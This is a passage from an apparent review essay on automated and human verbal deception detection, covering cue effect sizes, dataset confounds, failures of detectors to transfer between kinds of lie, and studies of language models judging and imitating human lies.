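An effect size can be converted into the accuracy of a detector that uses a single cue. Suppose that half the texts are lies, and that the cue follows a bell curve of the same width in lies and in truths. The centres of the two curves are g standard deviations apart. The best rule is to draw a line halfway between them and call everything on one side a lie. The line is then g/2 from each centre, so the share of texts on the correct side is

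accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the average absolute effect of 0.26, this gives Φ(0.13), or about 55%. For variety of content words, the strongest cue in the table, it gives Φ(0.24), just under 60%. The typical cue in DePaulo and colleagues' analysis would give 52%. Real word counts don't follow neat bell curves, especially in short texts where many categories score zero, so these are approximations.

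People do about as badly. Hauch cites an analysis of more than 24,000 judgments in which human judges were right 54% of the time. A later meta-analysis suggests that this is because the cues they use are not very informative, rather than because they look for the wrong things.

A detector also looks more useful in a balanced experiment than it would be in practice. Suppose that 5% of the reviews on a site are fake and that a detector classifies 60% of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would flag 30 of the 50 fakes and 380 of the 950 honest ones, so about 93% of the flagged reviews would be honest.

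Trained human raters can find larger differences than a word counter, but they still misjudge many statements. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which courts in many countries accept, a rater looks for features of real memories such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps. Based on an optimistic estimate of how well this works, Brennen and Magnussen report that a rater who caught 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, while one who wrongly rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, those figures imply a g of nearly 1, twice the largest value in the table.

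Combining cues helps, but how much depends on whether they provide separate information. If n cues each have an effect of g and are independent of one another, their combined effect is

G = g√n

and accuracy is Φ(G/2). Five independent cues of 0.26 would reach about 61%, the same as LIWC's overall score in Newman and colleagues' experiments, and ten would reach about 66%. But cues overlap. Someone who tells a simpler story will probably write fewer words and use fewer exclusive words too. If every pair of cues has a correlation of r, and they all point the same way, the combined effect becomes

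G = g√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If the cues had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, ten of them would reach only 58% accuracy, and adding more similar cues would never raise it past 59%. Real cues vary in strength, and some overlap less than others, so a good combination can do better. Brennen and Magnussen put the theoretical limit for combined cues at about 70%.

More text from each person can also help, because a writer's rate of using a word is hard to estimate from a few sentences. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, collected 685 online games of Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to pass as ordinary townsfolk. They measured how often their classifier rated a random Mafia player's text as more suspicious than a random townsperson's, which would be 50% by guessing. The result was 59% for texts of at least 50 words and 68% for texts of at least 5,000 words, which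 are far longer than a typical hotel review.

### Cues that change with the setting

The averages in Hauch's analysis hide large differences between kinds of lie. For two cues, the table below divides the studies by how the liar communicated, and then by whether the event was unpleasant, such as a theft, or neutral, such as a routine task. Positive numbers again mean a cue is more common in truths.

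| Setting | Number of words | "I", "me", "my" |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Exchange by computer | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| Interview | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Conversation in person | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Neutral event | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| Negative event | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Liars wrote less than truth-tellers in most of these settings but more when they communicated by computer. They used "I" less than truth-tellers when they talked with someone in person or discussed something unpleasant, and more when nobody replied. Most reviews and articles in a training corpus resemble the top row, where the best-known cue, avoiding "I", is reversed. A reviewer who has never seen the hotel has a reason to write "I", because she needs readers to believe she was there.

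Liars' use of negative emotion words depends on the subject of the lie. They used many more of them than truth-tellers when describing personal experiences (−0.57), but not when faking an attitude (0.06). Motivation also matters, though not consistently. Liars with no particular incentive wrote much less than truth-tellers (0.47), while highly motivated liars wrote only slightly less (0.18), perhaps because they took more care. Yet highly motivated liars also used far more negative emotion words (−1.03). This figure comes from only two studies, and studies of highly motivated liars tend to involve real criminal cases, so the crime may explain the emotion better than the motivation does.

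*On lying and being lied to* shows that a theory's predictions can fail badly when the setting changes. In 242 transcripts of text chats, liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and used more words about the senses, such as "seeing" and "touching". The load theory and reality monitoring predict the opposite. But the liars referred to themselves less, as the distancing theory predicts. Their partners, who didn't know that anyone was lying, also changed their language, so a cue to lying may appear in the words of the person being deceived.

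Culture can reverse a cue as well. Hauch cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which White British participants used first-person pronouns most when telling the truth, and North African participants used them most when lying. Spanish speakers can leave out the pronoun and say "fui" for "I went", so a program that counts pronouns will often find none. All but four of the studies in Hauch's analysis used English texts, so the averages are weak evidence of how people lie in other languages.

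It is often hard to tell whether culture explains differences in how liars write. De Ruiter and Kachergis compare two studies by Zhou and colleagues. In one, American students who argued by email for a plan they knew was wrong wrote more than honest students. In the other, Chinese players who lied in an online Mafia game wrote less than honest players and used a more varied vocabulary. Zhou's team attributed the difference to culture and to the use of email in one study and chat in the other. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that effort could explain it instead. The American students had to take part and may have found lying the more interesting task, while the Chinese players had chosen to play and were keen to hunt for the liar.

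### Why the traces are so faint

The supposed causes also affect honest people, who struggle to remember, feel uncomfortable and leave out details too. Honest people also differ in how much they write and how often they use "I". All this ordinary variation makes a cue to lying harder to detect.

Liars can also edit out signs of their lying. Hauch describes an experiment by Derrick and colleagues that secretly recorded people's keystrokes as they answered questions on a computer. People took longer and deleted and rewrote more when they lied, but a reader of the final answer never sees those revisions. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, liars' accounts were noticeably shorter when handwritten (0.33) or spoken (0.26), but much less so when typed (0.10). Models learn mostly from finished text, which doesn't include a record of this editing.

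A deceptive account is rarely false throughout. Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to write a true account of something that had happened to them in the past two years and a version with lies that would gain them something. For instance, people who had been fined for speeding had to claim that someone else was driving. Participants then marked the lies, which made up 32% of the words on average. They traced 46% of the lies to their own past experiences and 34% to pure imagination.

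One participant had been in a car crash with her mother and her dog. Her honest account said that an elderly man had failed to stop at a junction and hit them. The version meant to win more compensation kept the dog, the traffic and the stop sign, but said that her mother had badly hurt her leg while shielding the dog. The writer could draw on a scene she remembered instead of inventing one. Reality monitoring uses missing detail as a sign of lying, but this account has plenty of detail, nearly all of it genuine.

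If only a third of the words in a deceptive text belong to lies and the rest read like the truth, the difference in a word's overall rate between deceptive and truthful texts shrinks to about a third. An effect of 0.48 would fall to 0.16, and accuracy would drop from just under 60% to about 53%.

Loconte and Kleinberg trained several detectors on these accounts. A classifier that used LIWC categories reached 58%, and the best, a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3, reached 64%. The accounts it classified correctly contained an average of 5.3 lies, against 4.4 in those it got wrong, which fits the idea that deception is harder to spot in accounts with fewer lies.

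The researchers also tried an earlier detector that had scored 79% on other collections, where the lies were mostly complete inventions. Its accuracy fell to 56% on theirs. It still recognised 76% of the true accounts but only 35% of the deceptive ones, and they conclude that it mistook partly true lies for truths. That is plausible, but the detector called about 70% of all the accounts truthful, and the same numbers would result if it tended to call any unfamiliar text truthful.

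One weakness of the design is that the instructions often called for exaggeration, which may be why the deceptive accounts were longer than the honest ones (145 words against 132). But people who lie to an insurer or an employer often want to exaggerate, so the extra length may be realistic.

The purpose of a lie also affected how often people used negative words. People who inflated their experience for a job interview used fewer than in their honest accounts (g of about 0.47 in the notation above), because they were making themselves look good. People who passed off a breakup as an argument used more (about −0.42), presumably because arguments are unpleasant to describe. A detector trained only on the interviews would learn that negative words suggest honesty, so it would misjudge the breakup accounts. A language model that reads enough of each kind could learn how people tend to lie in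 each case, but it would not find a single style of lying that covers both.

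## Whether lie detectors work outside the setting they were trained on

If a researcher trained a detector only on the job interviews and tested it on more interviews, it would look reliable, and she might never notice that what it had learned was wrong for breakups. Most published accuracy figures come from roughly this kind of test. When researchers have tried detectors on an unfamiliar kind of lie, accuracy has often dropped close to chance, although the average loss across the field looks much smaller.

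### How researchers build and test a detector

Building a detector starts with a collection of texts that someone has labelled as lies or truths. The researcher turns each text into numbers. These may be LIWC percentages, counts of words and phrases, or an embedding, a long list of numbers with which a neural network represents the text's meaning. She then fits a classifier to the labels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, computes

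p(lie | text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each x is a feature, such as the rate of "I", and each w is the weight the classifier gives it. Training adjusts b and the weights until the labelled lies get high probabilities and the truths get low ones. A more elaborate detector may fine-tune a language model on the raw text, but it is still fitted to the same labels.

A detector could do well on its training texts just by memorising them, so researchers hold some texts back for testing. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This shows how well the detector would do on more texts from the same collection. But the test texts were written on the same platform and to the same instructions as the training texts, usually about the same topics and sometimes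 by the same people, so anything that happens to separate lies from truths in the nine parts will probably do so in the tenth.

Suppose the instructions to people writing fake hotel reviews mention Chicago, and 60% of the fakes repeat the name, compared with 20% of an equal number of genuine reviews. (These numbers are invented.) A detector that labels a review fake whenever it mentions Chicago, and genuine otherwise, correctly classifies 60% of the fakes and 80% of the genuine reviews, or 70% overall. Ten-fold cross-validation on the same reviews would still give 70%. On a site where paid and honest reviewers name the city equally often, the same detector does no better than chance.

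A lie detector can be less accurate on new people even when the kind of lie stays the same. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, asked people to write true or false statements about their weekend plans. A classifier sorted more than 80% of the writers correctly in the first experiment, but only 63% in a new sample. That is still well above chance, but more than half of the apparent advantage over guessing was gone.

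### Learning the website instead of the lie

Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews are the best-known collection in which the label matches the source. The truthful reviews came from TripAdvisor customers and the deceptive ones from paid workers, so a classifier could get every label right just by telling the two groups apart.

In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) used smartphone reviews to measure how much this can matter. They recruited phone owners through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each owner reviewed the phone they liked most and the one they liked least, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews marked as verified purchases and matched them as closely as they could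 to the Prolific reviews by phone and star rating. They could then compare lies with truths while changing one thing at a time.

| Lies compared with truths | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both by owners on Prolific | 60% | 70% |
| Lies by non-owners, truths by owners, all on Prolific | 66% | 74% |
| Lies by owners on Prolific, truths from Amazon | 87% | 84% |
| Lies by non-owners on Prolific, truths from Amazon | 88% | 87% |

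Mixing reviews from Prolific and Amazon raised the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 60% to 87%. It did almost as well when Soldner and colleagues used it to separate truthful Prolific reviews from truthful Amazon ones. The Prolific writers used more commas and were more likely to write "smartphone", perhaps because they were answering a survey that asked for a smartphone review.

Some of the Amazon reviews may be fake, because sellers have found ways around the verified-purchase mark. That would make lies and truths harder to tell apart, but it wouldn't explain why the source was so easy to recognise. The experiment does show that accuracy can be about as high as the 89.8% on the hotel reviews even when lying itself contributes little. Because it used phone reviews, it doesn't show how much of the hotel result came from the source.

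Whether the reviewer has used the product is a different sort of confound. Most people who write fake reviews for money presumably haven't, so signs of ignorance could help a review site catch them. Those signs wouldn't help it catch a customer who stayed at a hotel and lied about the stay.

### Twenty-five years of accuracy figures

The hotel reviews matter because so many researchers have reused them. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) covers 289 reports, and about a quarter of them used the hotel reviews or their later extension. The reports describe 6,136 classification models, of which 3,653, from 161 reports and 97 datasets, had accuracy figures that could be pooled. For an equal mix of lies and truths, the pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

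That is far better than the roughly 55% that a typical single cue would give, but what it measures depends on how the texts were labeled. Only 12.5% of the reports used lies and truths that the researchers could verify, for example by having people describe an object or a video. Another 38% assigned participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 26%, the label was inferred, sometimes from reasonable evidence such as a court's verdict, and sometimes from weak evidence such as a reader's impression that a review looked fake. A detector trained on such impressions learns what people find suspicious, which may have little to do with who is lying.

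Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varies with the design of a study. Some of their results are below.

| Feature of the study | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Offline experiment | 62.0% |
| Online experiment | 80.5% |
| Online study with only partial control or randomisation | 84.7% |
| Verifiable lies and truths | 82.2% |
| Assigned but unverifiable lies and truths | 87.9% |
| Traditional statistical classifier | 79.9% |
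| Transformer such as BERT | 83.4% |
| Large language model, usually prompted | 78.7% |
| Cross-validation within a dataset | 81.1% |
| Test on a different dataset | 76.4% |

The data made a larger difference than the type of model. Transformers are the neural networks behind modern language models, and smaller ones such as BERT, when fine-tuned, scored 3.5 percentage points higher than older classifiers. Large language models scored slightly lower than the older classifiers, but most studies only prompted them, without training them to detect lies, so the comparison is partly between training and prompting.

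Loconte and colleagues suggest that online experiments score higher than offline ones because they supply more training texts, but confounds may also contribute. In the online studies with partial control, the median dataset has 1,600 texts, the same size as the extended hotel-review collection, which probably accounts for much of the category's high score.

All but one of the predicted accuracies in the table are higher than the pooled 74.4% because they come from a different statistical model. The model behind the pooled figure adjusts only for the balance of lies and truths and estimates accuracy at an even split. The model behind the table also includes the data source, the labels, the representation of the text, the type of classifier and the test procedure. For each row, it fixes one of these features and averages over the mix of the others among the 3,653 classifiers. That mix raises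 the predictions, since about 72% of the classifiers used online experiments or online studies with partial control, and 73% used assigned but unverifiable labels, both of which are associated with high accuracy. Some of the datasets are also unbalanced, which makes a high score easier to get. The difference between 81.1% and 76.4% is therefore more informative than either number.

Even the differences need some caution. For the weakest kind of inferred label, the second model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, which means that reversing every verdict would give 87.2%. Loconte and colleagues explain that these labels occurred almost entirely in data scraped from websites, so the model could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source. Other rows may have similar but less obvious problems.

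The researchers describe a ceiling of 70–75% because trained raters who look for signs of real memories reach about 70% accuracy, and interviews designed to increase a liar's mental effort reach about 71%. The agreement between such different methods is some evidence for a ceiling. But 74.4% is an average, and several detectors score above 80% on their own datasets, so it can't be an upper limit. Most detectors may well score lower than 74.4% in use. Only 24% of the 6,136 models were tested on an independent dataset, and many studies of trained raters tested a method on the same small sample they had used to set it up.

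### Opinions, memories and plans

In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) tested how well a detector trained on one kind of lie works on another, which an average over many studies can't show. They used two of the smaller versions of Google's language model FLAN-T5 and three collections of texts: 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion and cannabis, 5,506 stories about personal experiences, and 1,640 descriptions of plans. About half the texts in each collection were deceptive. They fine-tuned the model on one, two or all three collections. Each person in the opinion collection had written several texts, so the researchers put all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set to prevent the model from doing better by recognising the writer.

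| Tested on | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% | 79.9% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% | 72.3% |

The larger model's accuracy fell by between 16 and 33 percentage points on a kind of lie it hadn't been trained on, and the smaller model did about as badly. Loconte and colleagues conclude that there are no universal rules for detecting lies that a model could learn.

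Guessing would almost never reach 54.2% accuracy on 5,506 stories, so something did carry over. By the conversion used earlier, that accuracy corresponds to a g of about 0.2, no more than a single ordinary cue. The result is useless for judging anyone's honesty, but it favors the view that lies share a faint trace over the view that they share nothing.

A detector that relies on text length can fail when the type of statement changes. Truthful opinions averaged 67 words and deceptive ones 51, and truthful memories were also longer than invented ones (270 words against 241). For plans, however, the lies were longer (54 words against 47). A detector that had learned from opinions and memories to treat short texts as suspicious would tend to mistake long false plans for true ones. Concrete words were also an inconsistent cue. They were more common in true memories and plans than in false ones,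 but more common in false opinions than in true ones, perhaps because people find it hard to argue abstractly for a view they don't hold.

The memories are also an odd sample of lies, because their collectors wanted to compare remembering with imagining. One person wrote about a real event, and another received a short summary of it and made up a story to match. The second writer had no memory of the event and no reason to mislead anybody. Some of the 80.6% may therefore reflect the difference between remembering and inventing, which would matter less for liars who change one detail of something they lived through.

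The results in the last column of the table are more encouraging, because one model trained on all three collections did about as well on each as a model trained on that collection alone. The model may have learned a common rule, but the poor results in the middle column make it more likely that it learned a separate set of patterns for each collection and used the subject of the text to select which to apply.

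### Fourteen collections side by side

For a wider comparison, Velutharambath and Klinger (2023), in *UNIDECOR*, put 14 English collections into one format, including reviews, opinions, court testimony, television games and online strategy games. They first checked whether familiar cues pointed the same way in each collection. In 8 of the 14, "I" was associated with deception, although the distancing theory predicts that liars avoid the word.

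The exact count is somewhat uncertain. Velutharambath and Klinger name only two collections as exceptions, and the opinions that FLAN-T5 learned from aren't among them. Two later analyses of those opinions, by Loconte and colleagues and by Velutharambath and colleagues, found that liars referred to themselves less. Changing the entry for those opinions would still leave "I" more common in lies in half of the collections. No other cue was consistent across settings either.

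They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on each collection in turn and tested it on all the others. Most of the detectors did best on the collection they came from. The results use a measure called F1, calculated here for lies:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of lies caught, FP the number of truths wrongly flagged and FN the number of lies missed. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches no lies, even if its accuracy is high. In Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal, about 95% of the messages are truthful, so a detector can be about 95% accurate by calling every message honest. RoBERTa reached that accuracy without catching a single lie, so its F1 was 0.

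The F1 for the Mafia games was also zero, even though de Ruiter and Kachergis found signs of lying in the same data. The texts average nearly 4,700 tokens, of which RoBERTa can read only about the first 500 at once, and only 23% of the texts come from deceptive players.

Velutharambath and Klinger report better transfer between similar collections, which would suggest that a detector can cope with new liars of a familiar type. A detector trained on Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews reached an F1 of 0.76 on another set of reviews, the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, and one trained on the Boulder corpus reached 0.66 on the hotel reviews. The 0.66 is no evidence of transfer, because a detector that calls everything a lie scores 0.67 on a collection that is half lies.

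The 0.76 is the study's most promising example of transfer, but it is harder to judge because the study gives conflicting counts for the Boulder reviews. According to its text, 451 of the 1,492 reviews are truthful, but according to its table, 451 are deceptive. If the table is right, labeling every review deceptive would score 0.46, and 0.76 is a real success. If the text is right, labeling every review deceptive would score 0.82, better than the trained detector, so the 0.76 may not show transfer.

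### Arguments that nobody could tell apart

Neither of these comparisons can show whether a detector fails because the new lies look different or because it originally succeeded by relying on artefacts, which are accidental features of the data collection. Velutharambath and colleagues tried to remove these artefacts by building three collections, called DEFABEL, in which the same kind of participant wrote both lies and truths about the same statements under the same instructions.

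The statements concerned facts on which people disagree, such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps. For the first German collection, participants argued for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. The researchers worried that arguing for a claim might persuade people of it, so they changed the order for a second German collection and an English one. Participants first picked the statement they believed most firmly out of ten, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

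None of the cues they measured had a statistically significant link with deception in any of the three collections. They also tried four traditional classifiers, fine-tuned BERT-family models and prompted large language models, and compared the results with those on four older English collections. They ran the final tests of the trained detectors on topics absent from the training texts. On the older opinion collection also used with FLAN-T5, the traditional classifiers and the fine-tuned model reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8, averaged over lies and truths. Every type of detector stayed near chance on DEFABEL and did worse than random guessing in the final test on the first German collection.

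The language models' results depended heavily on the prompt. With a simple prompt, they tended to call the arguments truthful. Smaller models asked to reason step by step tended to call nearly everything deceptive. Showing the models similar labelled examples helped considerably with the opinions and with a collection of one-sentence lies, but not with DEFABEL, where the best scores were generally between 0.53 and 0.57. GPT-4o did not do notably better than GPT-4o-mini, nor did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model do notably better than an 8-billion-parameter one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results don't show how well a current model would do.

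DEFABEL is good evidence against strong, dependable cues, but it can't rule out the weak ones that psychologists usually report. The English collection has only 804 texts, and the researchers applied a strict correction because they tested many cues at once. If they tested 50, a cue would need a correlation of about 0.12 to count as significant, which corresponds to a g of about 0.23. Word count and exclusive words, two of the better cues in Hauch's meta-analysis, were only about that strong, and a test on the English texts would miss cues of that size nearly half the time. The correlations for the one-sentence lies were about as weak as DEFABEL's, yet some were significant in a collection of 7,168 sentences.

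### How much carries over

Defenders of lie detection can reply that verbal cues to deception would be hard to find in DEFABEL. Most theories of these cues concern people describing events, while DEFABEL's writers argued for claims. Someone asked to defend a claim they don't believe can look for the best available reasons, as a debater would, and need not feel guilty or keep a false story consistent.

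The smartphone experiment supports this reply. Smartphone owners wrote lies and truths from their own experience, on the same platform and under similar instructions, and a classifier still told them apart 60–70% of the time. The best result on Loconte and Kleinberg's accounts of real events with lies mixed in was similar, at 64%. Deception seems to leave some trace when people write about their own experiences, even without the artefacts that produced the highest scores.

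However, the form of the text can't be the whole explanation. The older opinion collection also consists of arguments, and detectors did well on it even when the topics changed. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect regularities in how its collectors gathered it, though they haven't identified any that would account for the result. Another possibility is that people have more to say for their real views on abortion than for views they reject, while few people have a personal stake in factual claims such as what a camel's hump contains. The extra length of the honest opinions would then be a real effect of lying rather than an artefact, but length would still be a poor guide to false weekend plans, which run longer than true ones.

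In the meta-analysis, detectors lost an average of 4.7 percentage points when tested on a different dataset instead of by cross-validation. This small average loss does not rule out large losses in some new settings, because the different datasets include both a second sample of people doing the same task and a switch from opinions to memories. If three quarters of the tests used closely related datasets and showed no loss, while the remaining quarter showed a loss of 19 points, the average would still be about 4.7.

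The estimate also compares 821 results on different datasets with 1,758 from cross-validation, instead of tracking each detector from its home dataset to a new one. It adjusts for the other recorded differences between the studies, but researchers choose where to test, and some may choose datasets where they expect success. The loss in accuracy also depends on where a detector starts, because the meta-analysis measures the shift in log odds. The same shift would take a detector from 76% accuracy to about 68%. A modest average is still compatible with near-chance results for particular pairs of training and test datasets, so for anyone planning to use a detector on a new kind of lie, the closest available pair is a better guide than the average.

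These results count against at least the simplest version of the view that models inherit liars' wording, because some of liars' verbal habits reverse between lies about opinions and lies about plans. They fit the thin-signal view better, since the signal that remains when the setting changes is about as strong as one weak cue. If the role view is right, detectors should transfer among similar kinds of liar, but the evidence for that is weaker than the review results first suggest.

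FLAN-T5's failure is also evidence about pretraining, because the model was trained on a great deal of human text before it was fine-tuned on labelled lies. If pretraining had taught it a strong general pattern in how liars sound, fine-tuning on two kinds of lie might have been enough for it to detect a third. It wasn't, but fine-tuning tends to exploit whatever separates the labels most easily, so a fainter general pattern could have gone unused. Loconte and colleagues propose training one large model on all the available datasets, across languages and kinds of deception, in the hope that it would learn cues that generalise. The fair test of such a model would be a kind of lie that its developers had kept out of the training data.

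## How well models recognise and imitate human lies

If pretraining taught models how liars write, they should be able to detect human lies without the labelled examples that FLAN-T5 needed, and to write lies with the same faint signs of deception. Researchers have tested both abilities. The detection results are hard to interpret at first because some models classify nearly every statement as truthful and others classify nearly every statement as a lie.

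### Trusting and suspicious judges

The earliest models tested on distinguishing lies from truths showed a strong truth bias, which is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge statements truthful. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) gathered nearly 1,000 judgments of lies and truths from people and models. People were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the statements truthful, while the models called 67–99% of them truthful.

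Newer models differ more from one another. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 of Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews, half of them fake. The models included three pairs, each from one company, in which one model was trained to reason step by step before answering. The reasoning models called 59% of the reviews truthful on average, and the others 71%. But the DeepSeek pair showed the opposite pattern. When asked a neutral question, R1, the reasoning model, called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, while V3 called 60% truthful.

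A model can also judge too many statements to be lies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. It judged 72% of people's statements about their friends to be true, but it labelled as liars more than three quarters of the people questioned about cheating. In one study, Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. This bias lowers accuracy when most people are honest. With a realistic proportion of liars, Gemini was 15.9% accurate on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy.

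### Separating ability from bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well a judge tells lies from truths, whatever its bias:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, F is the share of truths that it calls lies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0, no matter how often it calls statements true. d′ has the same units as g, so an unbiased judge facing equal numbers of lies and truths would reach an accuracy of Φ(d′/2). The last column below is calculated from the published rates, including the GPT-3.5 results from Markowitz and Hancock's experiments.

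| Judge | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, neutral question | 1% | 99.75% | 51% | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5, told that half were lies | 45% | 78% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral question | 33% | 92% | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| o3, neutral question | 59% | 75% | 67% | 0.90 |
| o3, told that the text might be deceptive | 75% | 74% | 74.5% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, in its suspicious study | 86% | 20% | 53% | 0.21 |

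GPT-3.5 seems to have a weak ability to detect lies, masked by a bias toward judging statements true. With a neutral question, it caught about one lie in a hundred. When the researchers told it that half the statements were lies, its accuracy rose by ten points, but its d′, which measures how well it separates lies from truths, hardly changed. However, d′ is only a rough estimate when the rates are so extreme. Similarly, o3 was more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku on the neutral question only because it was less biased toward judging statements true. Gemini has the opposite problem, in that it caught most of the lies, but an unbiased judge with the same d′ would be right only 54% of the time.

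Truth bias can also be reasonable. Suppose that 5% of statements are lies and that a judge has a d′ of 0.5. The judge should call a statement a lie only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest person. Cues that weak would almost never supply such evidence, so the most accurate policy is to believe everyone. Most of what people write is presumably honest, and a model that learned this from its corpus would have good reason to trust statements until someone told it that half of them were false.

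### What the more accurate judges may be detecting

The 74.5% that o3 scored is impressive for a model without special training, but it comes from the hotel reviews, where a text's source can reveal its label. The reviews have also been public since 2011, so o3's training data may have included some of them with their labels.

Models' accuracy at detecting lies depends heavily on the material. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) put a few labelled examples in the prompt before asking models to judge a new text. GPT-4o's best results were 79.6% on statements from court trials, 74.5% on the hotel reviews and 55.7% on people's descriptions of friends and others they knew. The descriptions are probably the fairest test, because the same people gave both the true and the false ones. The trial labels came from verdicts, and because the trials were public, GPT-4o's training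 data may have included some of the outcomes.

Part of GPT-4o's success on the hotel reviews came from the choice of examples. It did best when a search program picked the reviews most similar to the one being judged. For a fake review, about seven of the ten most similar were also fake, so a judge could do well by repeating the most common label among them.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy much further. On the hotel reviews, a small Llama model reached 63% when prompted with examples and 92% after fine-tuning. On the descriptions of friends, Gemma 2, an open model from Google, rose from 55% to 67%. The models made little use of whatever separates lies from truths in these collections until they were trained on many labelled cases.

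Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) also found in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* that fine-tuned models generally did best. One exception was the Boulder corpus of reviews, where no model beat always answering "deceptive". They counted 1,041 deceptive and 451 truthful reviews in that corpus. This supports the less favourable reading of Velutharambath and Klinger's best transfer result, that their detector did worse than labelling every review deceptive.

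### Supplying the theory

A model might fail at lie detection because it doesn't use the right theory. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested this with seven theories, including the verifiability approach and information manipulation theory. They collected 50 works on the theories, many recommended by the theories' developers. For each statement, a search program found the six most relevant passages from the works on one theory and gave them to the model. Four models judged 700 statements under each theory, with and without the passages, making 39,200 judgments in total.

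The models' accuracy at detecting lies was 54.5% with passages from the literature on the theory and 54.6% without them, about the same as people's. The models that received no passages still got a summary of the theory's principles, so the comparison shows that reading the literature adds nothing to a summary, but not how accurate the models would have been with neither.

The choice of theory mainly affected how often the models judged statements to be truthful. They labelled 32% of the statements truthful under the verifiability approach and 88% under truth-default theory, which holds that people usually tell the truth and usually believe each other. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59%, and was highest under a theory that has judges look for details and complications. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when the evidence was poor,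 but did not give them better evidence.

On transcripts of students denying that they had cheated, accuracy ranged from 30% to 73% depending on the theory. The spread could reflect bias as well as ability, because the smaller collections did not necessarily contain equal numbers of lies and truths. If most of the students lied, a theory that encourages suspicion would look accurate.

Models cite much of this theory without being given it. When Miah and colleagues asked for reasons, the models cited missing detail, vagueness, filler words and self-justification. Some of these cues have a basis in research, but the models applied them too freely. A Llama model labelled 16 descriptions of friends and acquaintances deceptive, citing vagueness, but 11 were true. People are often vague when they chat about someone they know. The models gave these reasons after answering, so the reasons may not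 be what produced the answers. When Papantoniou and colleagues asked two models which cues they had used, both often named pronouns and emotional words, but neither used them effectively to separate lies from truths.

### Lies written to the textbook

Papantoniou and colleagues also had Gemma 2 write lies. They gave it a definition of deception and asked it to write truthful and deceptive versions of reviews and opinions, using linguistic markers suited to each. The model wrote in five languages, each time in the role of a native speaker from one of six countries. In a second task, it rewrote truthful and deceptive texts written by people, using suitable markers and keeping truthful texts truthful and deceptive texts deceptive.

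The researchers then looked for features that correlated at 0.3 or more with whether a text was a lie or the truth, which corresponds to a g of roughly 0.6. This threshold is high, since the strongest cue in Hauch's table has a g of 0.48. Eight of the ten human collections had no such feature. Most of Gemma's rewrites of those eight had several, so the model had greatly exaggerated the difference between lies and truths.

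Gemma's lies closely matched textbook descriptions of lies. They were vaguer and easier to read than its truthful texts, with shorter words and sentences, fewer first-person and more third-person pronouns, and more present tense and less past tense. Some of this agrees with the pooled results for people, but much of it doesn't. Human liars don't reliably avoid "I", and they use slightly fewer tentative words than truth-tellers, whereas Gemma's lies tended to contain more hedges. Gemma's truthful texts also contained more negative emotion than its lies, while human liars on average use more angry words than truth-tellers. People who write fake reviews, however, often sound more positive than real customers.

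The cues did not vary noticeably between cultures, although they can among people. Gemma seems to have applied one general theory of lying to all of them, whereas a model that had learned lying from liars in each language might have picked up some of the differences.

Detectors that Papantoniou and colleagues had trained on human lies did poorly on the reviews Gemma invented, often no better than a simple baseline. They did better on the rewrites, probably because these kept some of the cues that marked the human originals as deceptive. The cues that Gemma exaggerated apparently differ from those that separate lies from truths in the human collections.

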